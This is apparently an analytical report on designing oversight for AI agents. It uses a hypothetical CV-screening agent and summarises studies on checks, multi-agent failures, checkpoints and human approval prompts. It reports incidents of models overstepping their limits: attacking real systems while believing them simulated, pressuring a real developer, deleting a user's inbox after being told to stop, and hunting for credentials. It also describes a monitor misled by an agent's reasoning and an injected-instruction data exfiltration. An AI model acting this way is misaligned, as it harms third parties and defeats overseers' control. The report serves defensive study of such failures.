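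The model's actions also did not always match its statements. Anthropic edited the log at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It dropped the original plan only after a blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

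After its practice target had shut down, an internal research model tested its surroundings at length and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. In the original run, it later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that moment, so the good outcome was partly luck.

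Claude Opus 4.7 held a different false belief. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, because the company was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of answers. When then asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. More proof that the company was real made little difference to its behaviour, because it already recognised that.

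In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it moved on to other systems, which it described as part of the exercise.

A separate incident shows how an agent's notes can carry a belief forward. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, including one in which it put pressure on a real software developer. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), when the model's notes were edited before the attack to warn of harm to real people, the share of replays in which it started the attack fell from 83% to 13%.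 Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the people were real. Anthropic's explanation is that the model's own progress notes made its course look already validated.

Anthropic's first account described the three incidents then known as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September the company said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said. The revision seems right, given how little Mythos 5's stated doubts affected what it did.

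The conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to break into something and ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's released products. AI graders scored most of the experiments. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the scenario, where Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so neither figure shows how often they would happen in ordinary use. A belief could still survive the same way in routine work. If the hiring agent once noted that an applicant's file was test data, it might read the applicant's complaint as part of the test.

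### Which checks would have reached the mistakes

For each of the 95 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded every type of check that could have detected the mistake and acted on the affected part of the system. They also recorded which of these was the most direct.

| Check | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% | 11 |
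| Task and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Beliefs re-checked against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rules for stalling and stopping | 40% | 14 |
| A source for each stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Automatic rules on each tool call | 32% | 3 |
| Tests of the result | 21% | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 19% | 4 |
| Separation of trusted instructions from untrusted data | 4% | 1 |
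| Checkpoint and restore | 1% | 0 |

Nobody re-ran the agents with any of these checks in place. "Would have reached" means that the check had access to the problem, but could still have missed it. The judge's 74% is close to the 72% of runs that contained contrary evidence because a judge that reads everything has access to any evidence in the run.

The ranking also depends on the tasks, which were mostly answering questions and writing programs in closed environments. No run in the sample affected an outside system. Automatic rules on tool calls would probably rank higher for agents that send emails or move money. The low figure for separating instructions from data is weak evidence of how useful that measure would be for agents that read hostile text.

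### What each check catches, misses and costs

Fixing the task at the start means writing down the intended outcome, the limits of the agent's authority and what counts as evidence of success, in a form the agent can't change. This catches drift and bad handovers. In ten of the 95 runs, a managing agent had given its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, which a comparison with the original would have exposed. Limits on authority would also have addressed Opus 4.7's mistake. When Anthropic added a notice to the real company's system that access wasn't permitted, the share of replays in which the model did anything there fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

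A written limit can become less effective as a run goes on. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Important limits should therefore be enforced by the harness, which can block a call at step 500 as easily as at step 1. The main drawback is the staff time needed before the run, and the harness will also block some legitimate actions that nobody foresaw. If the employer writes "ten years of experience" for a job that needs two, the harness will apply the wrong requirement to all 500 applicants.

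Requiring a source for each stored fact works best against fabrication. The harness accepts "four years as a nurse" only with a pointer to the supporting line of the CV, so this was the most direct check in more runs than any other. Separating observations from conclusions would also help, because "this is a simulation" would then enter the notes as the model's own inference, which a later step could revisit. But a pointer shows only where a fact came from. The agent may have misread the line, the source may be out of date, or the CV may be false. The method also requires extra storage and a record of which conclusions depend on which facts, so that correcting a date also marks any score based on it as out of date.

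Re-checking a belief against the environment means reading the real state again before acting on that belief. A command that prints the current folder would have revealed GPT-5's mistake at step 3. In the hiring agent, the harness could fetch the applicant's record again just before step 8 and compare the name, the status and the address. Each re-check adds a call and some delay, so it makes sense to reserve them for beliefs that many later steps depend on, or that the agent is about to use to make an outside change.

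Re-checking can't help with things the agent has no way to observe, and the agent still has to interpret the result. The research model, for example, ran many tests of whether the internet was real and drew the wrong conclusion. Where ordinary code can do the comparison, the agent doesn't have to interpret the result. Agents also miss plausible wrong values more often than explicit tool errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

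A judge, usually another AI model, can catch mistakes of meaning that code can't, such as a score that doesn't follow from the CV. But the 74% in the table is an upper limit, and the closest thing to a real test gave much lower numbers. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs and decide whether each had already passed the point of no return. Given only the task's name, it caught 18.2% of the runs that had. Adding the core requirements increased that to 28.8%, and its detection of ignored requirements rose from 3% to 22%. It rarely gave false alarms early in successful runs (2–3%), but it flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the point of no return. So a judge needs the task's requirements, and even then it is better at confirming a failure than at catching it in time to prevent it.

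The other material the judge reads matters just as much. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But for the research model, the same monitor raised an alarm only because that model had written about the harm; its actions alone looked harmless. An overseer who can run two passes should probably run one with the agent's reasoning and one without.

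A second judge catches fewer of the remaining errors if it relies on the same source as the first. The pair's miss rate is the first judge's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the errors the first one missed. If each judge misses 30% of errors independently, the pair misses 9%. But if the second judge misses 80% of the errors that the first missed, the pair misses 24%, only six percentage points better than the first judge alone. If the first judge read only the agent's summary, giving the second the original CV is likely to help more than having a different model read the same summary.

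Stop rules end a run that has stopped making progress. They would have cut short the 81 turns spent waiting for Alex Turner. In the coding runs, 82% of failed agents kept working after the point of no return, and the most wasteful habit was repairing the wrong problem. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed ones a median of twelve. These figures give a starting point for a limit, but it can't be strict, since half of the successful recoveries took at least five steps. A tight limit would end some runs that would have succeeded, and somebody has to deal with the unfinished tasks.

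These rules miss agents that finish promptly with a wrong answer, which is how a hiring agent would most likely fail. The rules also require that the agent have a working way to exit. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end the task without penalty, the model used it within four turns in every replay that started from the moment its target went down. The Opus 4.6 version tried to stop but had no command that worked. An agent that restarts with the same false belief is likely to need stopping again, as Magentic-One's loops show.

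For the hiring agent, I would start with fixed requirements, limits in the harness and a source for each fact behind a score, because ordinary code can enforce most of these on every run. A judge could then compare the score with the original CV before step 7, while a mistake is still easy to correct.

### Why restoring a checkpoint can repeat the damage

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state, such as its context and files, which the harness can restore after a failure. It detects nothing by itself, which probably explains its 1% in the table. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore assessed recovery separately, and judged that restoring the agent to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs the plan, the task description or a stopping rule was faulty, and the restored agent would have followed it again. In the other four, the mistake had already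 spread to state that several agents shared.

Restoring a checkpoint is more dangerous when the agent has already changed something outside itself. Suppose an agent sends a payment, the bank carries it out, and the confirmation gets lost. The harness registers a failure and restores the checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again. Conventional software guards against this with an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat. But the language model writes the request again after the restore, and if the key depends on the wording, a slightly different request gets a new key and the bank treats it as a new payment.

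Wang, Wen and colleagues cite several tests of this problem. In *Safe to Resume?* (2026), Wu and colleagues examined checkpoints and restores in five agent frameworks and demonstrated a double payment. In UndoBench, a test of how agents recover, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, another test, putting an idempotency key on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

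The harness should therefore create the key itself, from things that don't change between attempts. For the hiring agent, that could be the job, the applicant number and the type of message. It should also keep a log of completed outside actions that a restore doesn't erase. If the restored agent tries to book the same interview again, the harness can return the earlier confirmation instead of making a second booking. If the log shows a request with no confirmation, the harness should check with the calendar or email service whether the request went through before retrying it.

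Holding actions back is even safer where the task allows it. The harness could queue outgoing emails until the checks finish and delete any that turn out to be wrong, though this would delay the rest.

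## Choosing between one agent and several

Companies sometimes split a task among several agents to finish sooner or to have one agent catch another's mistakes. But information can get lost at each handover, and a problem that a single agent would have fixed may go unfixed because no agent treats it as its own. A team can do much better or much worse than one agent, depending on the task and on who checks the whole result.

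### How a mistake passes between agents

Suppose the employer replaces the invented hiring agent with three agents. One parses the CV, another scores the applicant, and the third sets the status and sends the email. The parsing agent finds a job with no end date and writes "about four years as a nurse, end date unclear". The harness shortens this note to "four years as a nurse" before passing it on. The scoring agent takes this as fact because the message omits the uncertainty. The emailing agent then treats the score as already checked, although no agent has compared it with the CV.

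*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a similar case, in which later agents in a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. Instructions that an attacker plants in a document can pass from one agent to the next in the same way.

Sometimes the message is wrong from the start. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had teams of agents arrange shared food orders and bookings. In 58% of the team runs with Claude Opus 5, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. This figure is rough because an AI judge identified the claims and the researchers didn't compare its labels with human ones.

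Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups:

- **System design:** an agent ignores the task's requirements, repeats finished steps or doesn't recognise when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent withholds information that another needs, ignores a message, or guesses when it should ask. "Misalignment" here means working at cross purposes.
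- **Verification:** the team stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

The lost end date belongs in the second group and the unchecked score in the third. Having a verifier in the team didn't solve the problem, because many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as confirming that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. Checking against the task's overall objective improved results. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the list of failure types is probably more useful now than any count of how often each occurred.

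### Tasks on which teams helped or hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked in parallel without communicating, and the harness joined their outputs without comparing them. In coordinated teams, one agent divided the task among workers, then checked and combined their results. In group discussions, all the agents exchanged messages over several rounds to reach a consensus. Hybrid teams had a coordinator but also let workers message one another.

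The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, team design and task set. Each design had the same tools, prompts and total budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (coordinator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (discussion) | −35% (independent) |
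| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (discussion) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (coordinator) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings while others researched the news and the effects on operations. Crafting an item, by contrast, takes a few steps that depend on one another. One coordinator assigned an agent to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which used tokens and achieved nothing.

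Kim and colleagues also report "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for discussions, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for coordinated teams, with a single agent at 1. These factors are estimates, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work failures between agents create. A factor of 17.2 can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because single agents already failed 53% of the time. The average failure rate rose only to 63% with independent agents and stayed at about 54% with a coordinator. The factors didn't significantly predict performance by themselves once the analysis included other measures, such as efficiency. The result supports having something compare the agents' outputs, but it doesn't show that a coordinator makes a system four times safer.

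Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is rough, since discussion between agents helped slightly on office tasks even though a single agent already succeeded on 62.9% of them. The models tested were from 2025, and stronger ones pass 45% on more kinds of work, which weakens the case for teams. But each team member had fewer tokens because the budget was fixed, and a company that paid for more might get better results. Coordinated teams already needed about 28 exchanges per task, compared with 7 for a single agent.

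### What group discussion does to a right answer

Discussion among agents mostly preserves the majority's initial answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks on subjects including medicine, finance, coding and ethics. Groups kept the right answer about 91% of the time when most agents began with it, but recovered only about a third of the time when most began with a wrong one. Correct minorities were more than twice as likely to fail as to succeed in changing the group's answer.

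Premature agreement appeared in 71% of the failed discussions and 20% of the successful ones. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and agents grew more confident even when they were wrong. The models tested were open-weight, some quite small, and stronger models may defend a right answer better. Even so, five agents agreeing on an applicant's score is much weaker evidence than five independent assessments.

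### Diffusion of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, though any of them would have dealt with it if alone. Psychologists have long studied it in bystanders to emergencies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models.

In one test, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose a balance between the two goals. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent split it among eight coding agents.

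With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An employer therefore can't infer a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

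An AI model read the sepsis logs and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely to do these things, and the differences accounted for 84% of the average gap. Agents often kept to their assigned part even after seeing harmful results. This left no agent responsible for the whole program, although overseers usually want agents to stay within their assigned tasks.

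The 84% is a statistical association, because the researchers didn't control which teams ran a test. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that could have been chance. Diffusion of responsibility is a convincing explanation for the sepsis results but a much weaker one for the news results.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. One was a safety lead, a coding agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Another was a safety document, a specification the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

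| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety lead and safety document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Safety lead alone | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document alone | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Only the combination worked reliably in both tasks, and even it didn't fully close the gap in the news task. Reviews didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. The lead's authority to change anything may have made the difference, but the experiment didn't test authority separately from responsibility.

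The safety scores don't penalize unnecessary treatment. A program can catch every sepsis case by treating every patient, so part of the improvement reflects greater caution rather than a better program.

### Agents that share a resource

The agents in the sepsis teams had a common goal. Paliskara and colleagues instead gave each agent a different user to serve and had the agents share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In 77 scenarios, they compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users.

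With a shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. The teams achieved 7% when they could not exchange messages. Many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent.

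For the computing budget, adding a lead that ranked jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. A lead barely helped with shared orders and bookings, where the problem was that an agent could check out before receiving another agent's message. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46% succeeded with no change and 47% with a lead in charge of checkout. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

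In the clinic, Opus 5 teams with direct messages booked about 70% of urgent patients successfully, while teams without them booked 81%. Both had shared patient notes, so a good common record may help more than a chat channel. Clear instructions helped most. Telling agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%.

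### One agent per applicant

One agent per applicant is the better default. The hiring agent's eight steps form a chain, so dividing them among specialist agents would add handovers and save little time. Office tasks are probably the closest match in the data from Kim and colleagues, and even the best team of agents gained only 6% on them.

The 500 applicants are separate tasks, however, and the employer can run many copies of the agent at once. Each copy produces its own result, so there is no joint answer to get wrong. But the copies share the interview calendar, so two could both find Tuesday at 10:00 free before either books it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents with identical prompts and evidence could all choose the same service, and when they did, they completed fewer jobs than if each had chosen partly at random.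 A booking tool that reserves a time while an agent is deciding would prevent double bookings without any discussion between agents.

If 60 applicants qualify for 40 interview times, the copies of the agent will fill the times in the order their runs finish. The employer should have every copy stop after scoring so that one program or coordinator can allocate the interviews by score. It should also give one person or agent responsibility for the overall results and the power to hold every email, because a copy that handles one applicant can't detect that the system has rejected nearly everyone.

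### When a checking agent is worth its cost

A checking agent costs money on every run, and it pays for itself only by catching mistakes in time that nothing else would have caught. It is worth having if:

p × c × (L − r) > k + f × r

Here p is the share of applicants who would get a wrong result without the check, c is again the share of mistakes the check catches in time, and L is the cost of a wrong result. k is the cost of running the check, f is the share of applicants it wrongly flags, and r is the cost of having a person look at a flag.

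In an invented example, 20 of the 500 applicants would get a wrong result, at a cost of €200 each. The check costs €0.50 per applicant and wrongly flags 25 people, and each flag takes €10 of a recruiter's time, so the checks and false flags cost €500 in total. If the checker catches half of the mistakes, it saves €1,900 after the recruiter's time on the correct flags. If it catches only a tenth, it saves €380, which is less than the €500 cost. L should also include the harm to a wrongly rejected applicant, which an employer's accounts would leave out.

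The value of c depends heavily on what the checker reads. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless they have something external to check against. Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. This effect was far larger than that of any change in team structure. The whole group had access to the documents, so the result is only indirect evidence about a separate checker.

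The checker therefore needs evidence that the worker didn't use, such as the original CV and the employer's wording of the job requirements, which the worker may have paraphrased wrongly. It should reach its own score before seeing the worker's score or reasoning, which could mislead it as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. If the worker used all the available evidence correctly and the remaining doubt is about a missing date, a second agent can't supply it, and the simplest remedy is to ask the applicant.

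## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Requiring approval before an action can prevent harm that a later review couldn't undo, but people tend to read requests less carefully as they receive more of them. An overseer therefore has to decide which actions justify a request and how to handle the rest.

### Listing and grading the actions

The first step is to list everything the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues call this the provider's foundational task, and their inventory covers external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The list should be based on what the tools permit, because the planned workflow leaves out other actions the agent could take. The hypothetical hiring agent is meant to send one email per applicant, but with an ordinary email account it can write to anyone, and with a database login that lets it change a status, it can often delete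 the record too.

The overseer then asks four questions about each action:

1. Can someone undo it, for how long, and at what cost?
2. How much harm would a mistake do?
3. How many people would one mistake affect?
4. How likely is the agent to be wrong about the facts, or about what it has permission to do?

The answers point to one of four treatments. Automatic execution suits actions that do little harm. Later review suits actions that matter but that someone can still correct when the reviewer gets to them. Approval first is for serious or irreversible actions, provided that a person could tell a right one from a wrong one. Prohibition is for harmful actions that the task never requires. For the hiring agent, the result might look like this:

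| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm from a mistake | People affected | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read CVs, web pages and calendar | Nothing to undo | Small by itself | One | Automatic |
| Interpret the job requirements | Yes, before scoring starts | Large | All 500 | Approval first, once per job |
| Record a score | Yes, until the status depends on it | Moderate | One | Later review of a sample |
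| Book and send an invitation | Partly, with an apology | Small to moderate | One applicant and an interviewer | Later review, or approval if unusual |
| Set status to "rejected" and send the email | Not after sending | Large | One | Approval first |
| Delete a record, or email an outside address | Often not | Large | Anyone | Prohibited |

The agent's interpretation of the requirements needs a person's approval because one misreading could affect every applicant. A list of actions that change something outside the agent would miss this step, since it changes nothing outside. Invitations and rejections use the same tools but are handled differently, and the harness can tell them apart by checking the status in the call.

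Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a working example of grading actions. Claude Code reads files automatically. It also edits files inside the project automatically, because a developer can review the edits and restore earlier versions. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. Its default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge a command by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents.

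Grading actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later, it asks to send that file, and the tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To catch this, the paper's monitor records which sources went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

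### Why an instruction is weaker than a technical limit

These treatments work only if software enforces them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirmation and continued after she told it to stop. Both instructions were only text for the model to read, and neither removed the agent's ability to delete messages.

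*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes instructions, which make a bad action less likely, from access control, which removes the action altogether. If the model produces the call despite an instruction, nothing prevents the action. But an agent without permission to delete can't delete, whatever its context contains. An approval step in the harness works similarly, because the call can't run until a person agrees. Either control would have protected the messages even if the inbox agent ignored its instruction.

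Agents can overstep without any attacker, as Anthropic's log of its own incidents shows. Asked to "clean up old branches", one agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production (live) database. A third hit a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials. Nobody can foresee every such shortcut and write an instruction against it, but a company can withhold the production password from an agent that needs only test data.

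A classifier is stronger than an instruction because it can block a call, but it can also be wrong. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, its classifier missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which makes the classifier's judgement less critical.

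Kaptein and colleagues point out that access control usually doesn't take into account what the agent did earlier, so an agent that may read a database and send email can also email out the database. The hiring agent also has to be able to send rejections, and permission settings can't separate deserved rejections from mistaken ones, so someone or something still has to judge each case.

### What people do with approval prompts

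Answering the 1,500 prompts for all of the hiring agent's outside changes would take 8.3 hours, a full working day, at 20 seconds each. The 20 seconds is an assumption, but Hossain and colleagues measured something comparable when they gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests were unsafe, and the researchers varied what the volunteers could see.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
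| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The final gain, from organising that information better, could be due to chance. At 33 seconds each, reviewing the hiring agent's 1,500 requests would take almost 14 hours. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

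Those volunteers made 12 decisions each, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Real reviewers see far more prompts and far fewer unsafe ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

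Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it had missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6%, so human approval added almost nothing. Anthropic produced this evidence for a product it was making the default, and the testers may have been less careful because their own code wasn't at risk. A recruiter may also be better at judging a rejection than a programmer is at judging an unfamiliar command. Even so, the gap is too large to assume that a person's approval provides much protection.

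Such results could come from approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention because there are too many prompts, or from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The drop during the session points to fatigue, but the low rate at the start suggests there was also another cause. The experiment doesn't separate fatigue from automation bias, and they need different remedies. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, while a reviewer who trusts the agent too much needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

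Many people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents' file incidents, found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. Rules that permanently allow certain commands can have the same effect as turning prompts off. Among Claude Code's command-line users, 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program.

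However, fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action themselves, a second relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The standing rules cut the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than when people reviewed every action.

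This happened mostly because of the rules people chose. They picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved much of what the agent asked for. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, 133 had a person's approval. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why people with fewer prompts approved more. But it suggests that an employer should decide the clear cases in advance and keep "ask" for cases where the reviewer will have new information.

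People do seem to push back on larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need more changes, or people may find them easier to judge than commands. Either way, this supports having the recruiter approve the interpretation of the job requirements before the first run.

### Reviewing only rejections and unusual cases

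Suppose that 60 of the 500 applicants qualify and the agent proposes to reject the other 440. The recruiter reviews each rejection in one prompt that covers both the status and the email. The recruiter also reviews ten invitations that the harness has marked as unusual, one per prompt. The 450 prompts take 2.5 hours at 20 seconds each, or just over four hours at 33 seconds. If the recruiter still sets aside the full 8.3 hours, each decision gets 67 seconds. Most applicants are rejected and still need a review, so most of the saving comes from asking once per applicant instead of three times.

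Reviewing only the rejections can stop more errors than reviewing every decision. Suppose 20 applicants would get a wrong result, 15 of them rejections and five invitations. A recruiter who reviews everything but catches only 13.6% of the mistakes, as in Anthropic's test, stops about three. One who reviews only the rejections and catches half of the mistakes stops seven or eight. The narrower review stops more errors once its catch rate passes about 18%. Half is an optimistic guess, and the employer would have to measure the actual rate.

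In this example, the recruiter still misses seven or eight of the wrong rejections. Nobody reviews the wrong invitations, which give unqualified people interviews, perhaps in place of someone better. If the agent reads "ten years of experience" as "two years", too many people qualify, and none of them appears among the rejections that the recruiter reviews. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV also wants an invitation, so a successful attack would produce the decision that gets the least review. The approved interpretation of the requirements guards against the misreading, and checking a random sample of invitations before they go out gives some protection against the other errors and attacks.

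Ordinary code should pick out the unusual cases wherever possible, such as scores near the cut-off, jobs without an end date, tool errors during the run, or a score that differs greatly from a similar applicant's. The agent can flag cases too. Claude Code stops to ask questions over twice as often on highly complex tasks as on very simple ones, so it has some sense of when it is unsure. But an agent has no reason to ask about a CV it has confidently misread.

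The approval prompt should contain the information the recruiter would need to disagree with the agent. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action as the monitor recorded it, its combined consequence, and links to the supporting evidence. For the hiring agent, the prompt could read, "Reject applicant 212. The job requires two years of experience. The agent counted 20 months, from these lines of the CV." Those lines would follow, with the employer's own wording of the requirement. If any detail of the tool call changes after approval, the harness should request approval again.

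An employer can also slow the reviewer down on purpose. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a sentencing system in which judges enter their own reasoning before they see the computer's risk score. A recruiter could do the same for a small share of the rejections, scoring each CV first and then comparing that score with the agent's result. Doing this for all 440 would take most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

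### Holding only the steps that depend on the decision

Kaptein and colleagues argue that the important choices in designing an approval are when to ask, what to show the reviewer, and what the approval allows in later steps. The agent can keep working while one action waits for approval. While the recruiter considers applicant 212, the harness needs to hold only that applicant's status change and email, and the agent can go on reading and scoring the other CVs.

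If the recruiter overturns a rejection, that applicant may need one of the 40 interview times, so the booking system should keep a few free until the reviews finish. An applicant may also withdraw or send a corrected CV during a long wait, so the harness should fetch the record again before it acts on an old approval. If nobody answers the approval request in time, the rejection should stay unsent.

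Holding up fewer applications also makes it easier for the recruiter to refuse approval. If one refusal stopped all 500 applications, the recruiter would be under pressure to approve doubtful cases to avoid delaying the rest.

### Whether the reviewer just takes the blame

Critics object that approval steps often protect the organisation more than the people affected. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while the safety driver was charged with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show, which was a serious lapse. But Htin argues that people predictably lose attention when they passively monitor a system that nearly always works, so the company's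 design also contributed.

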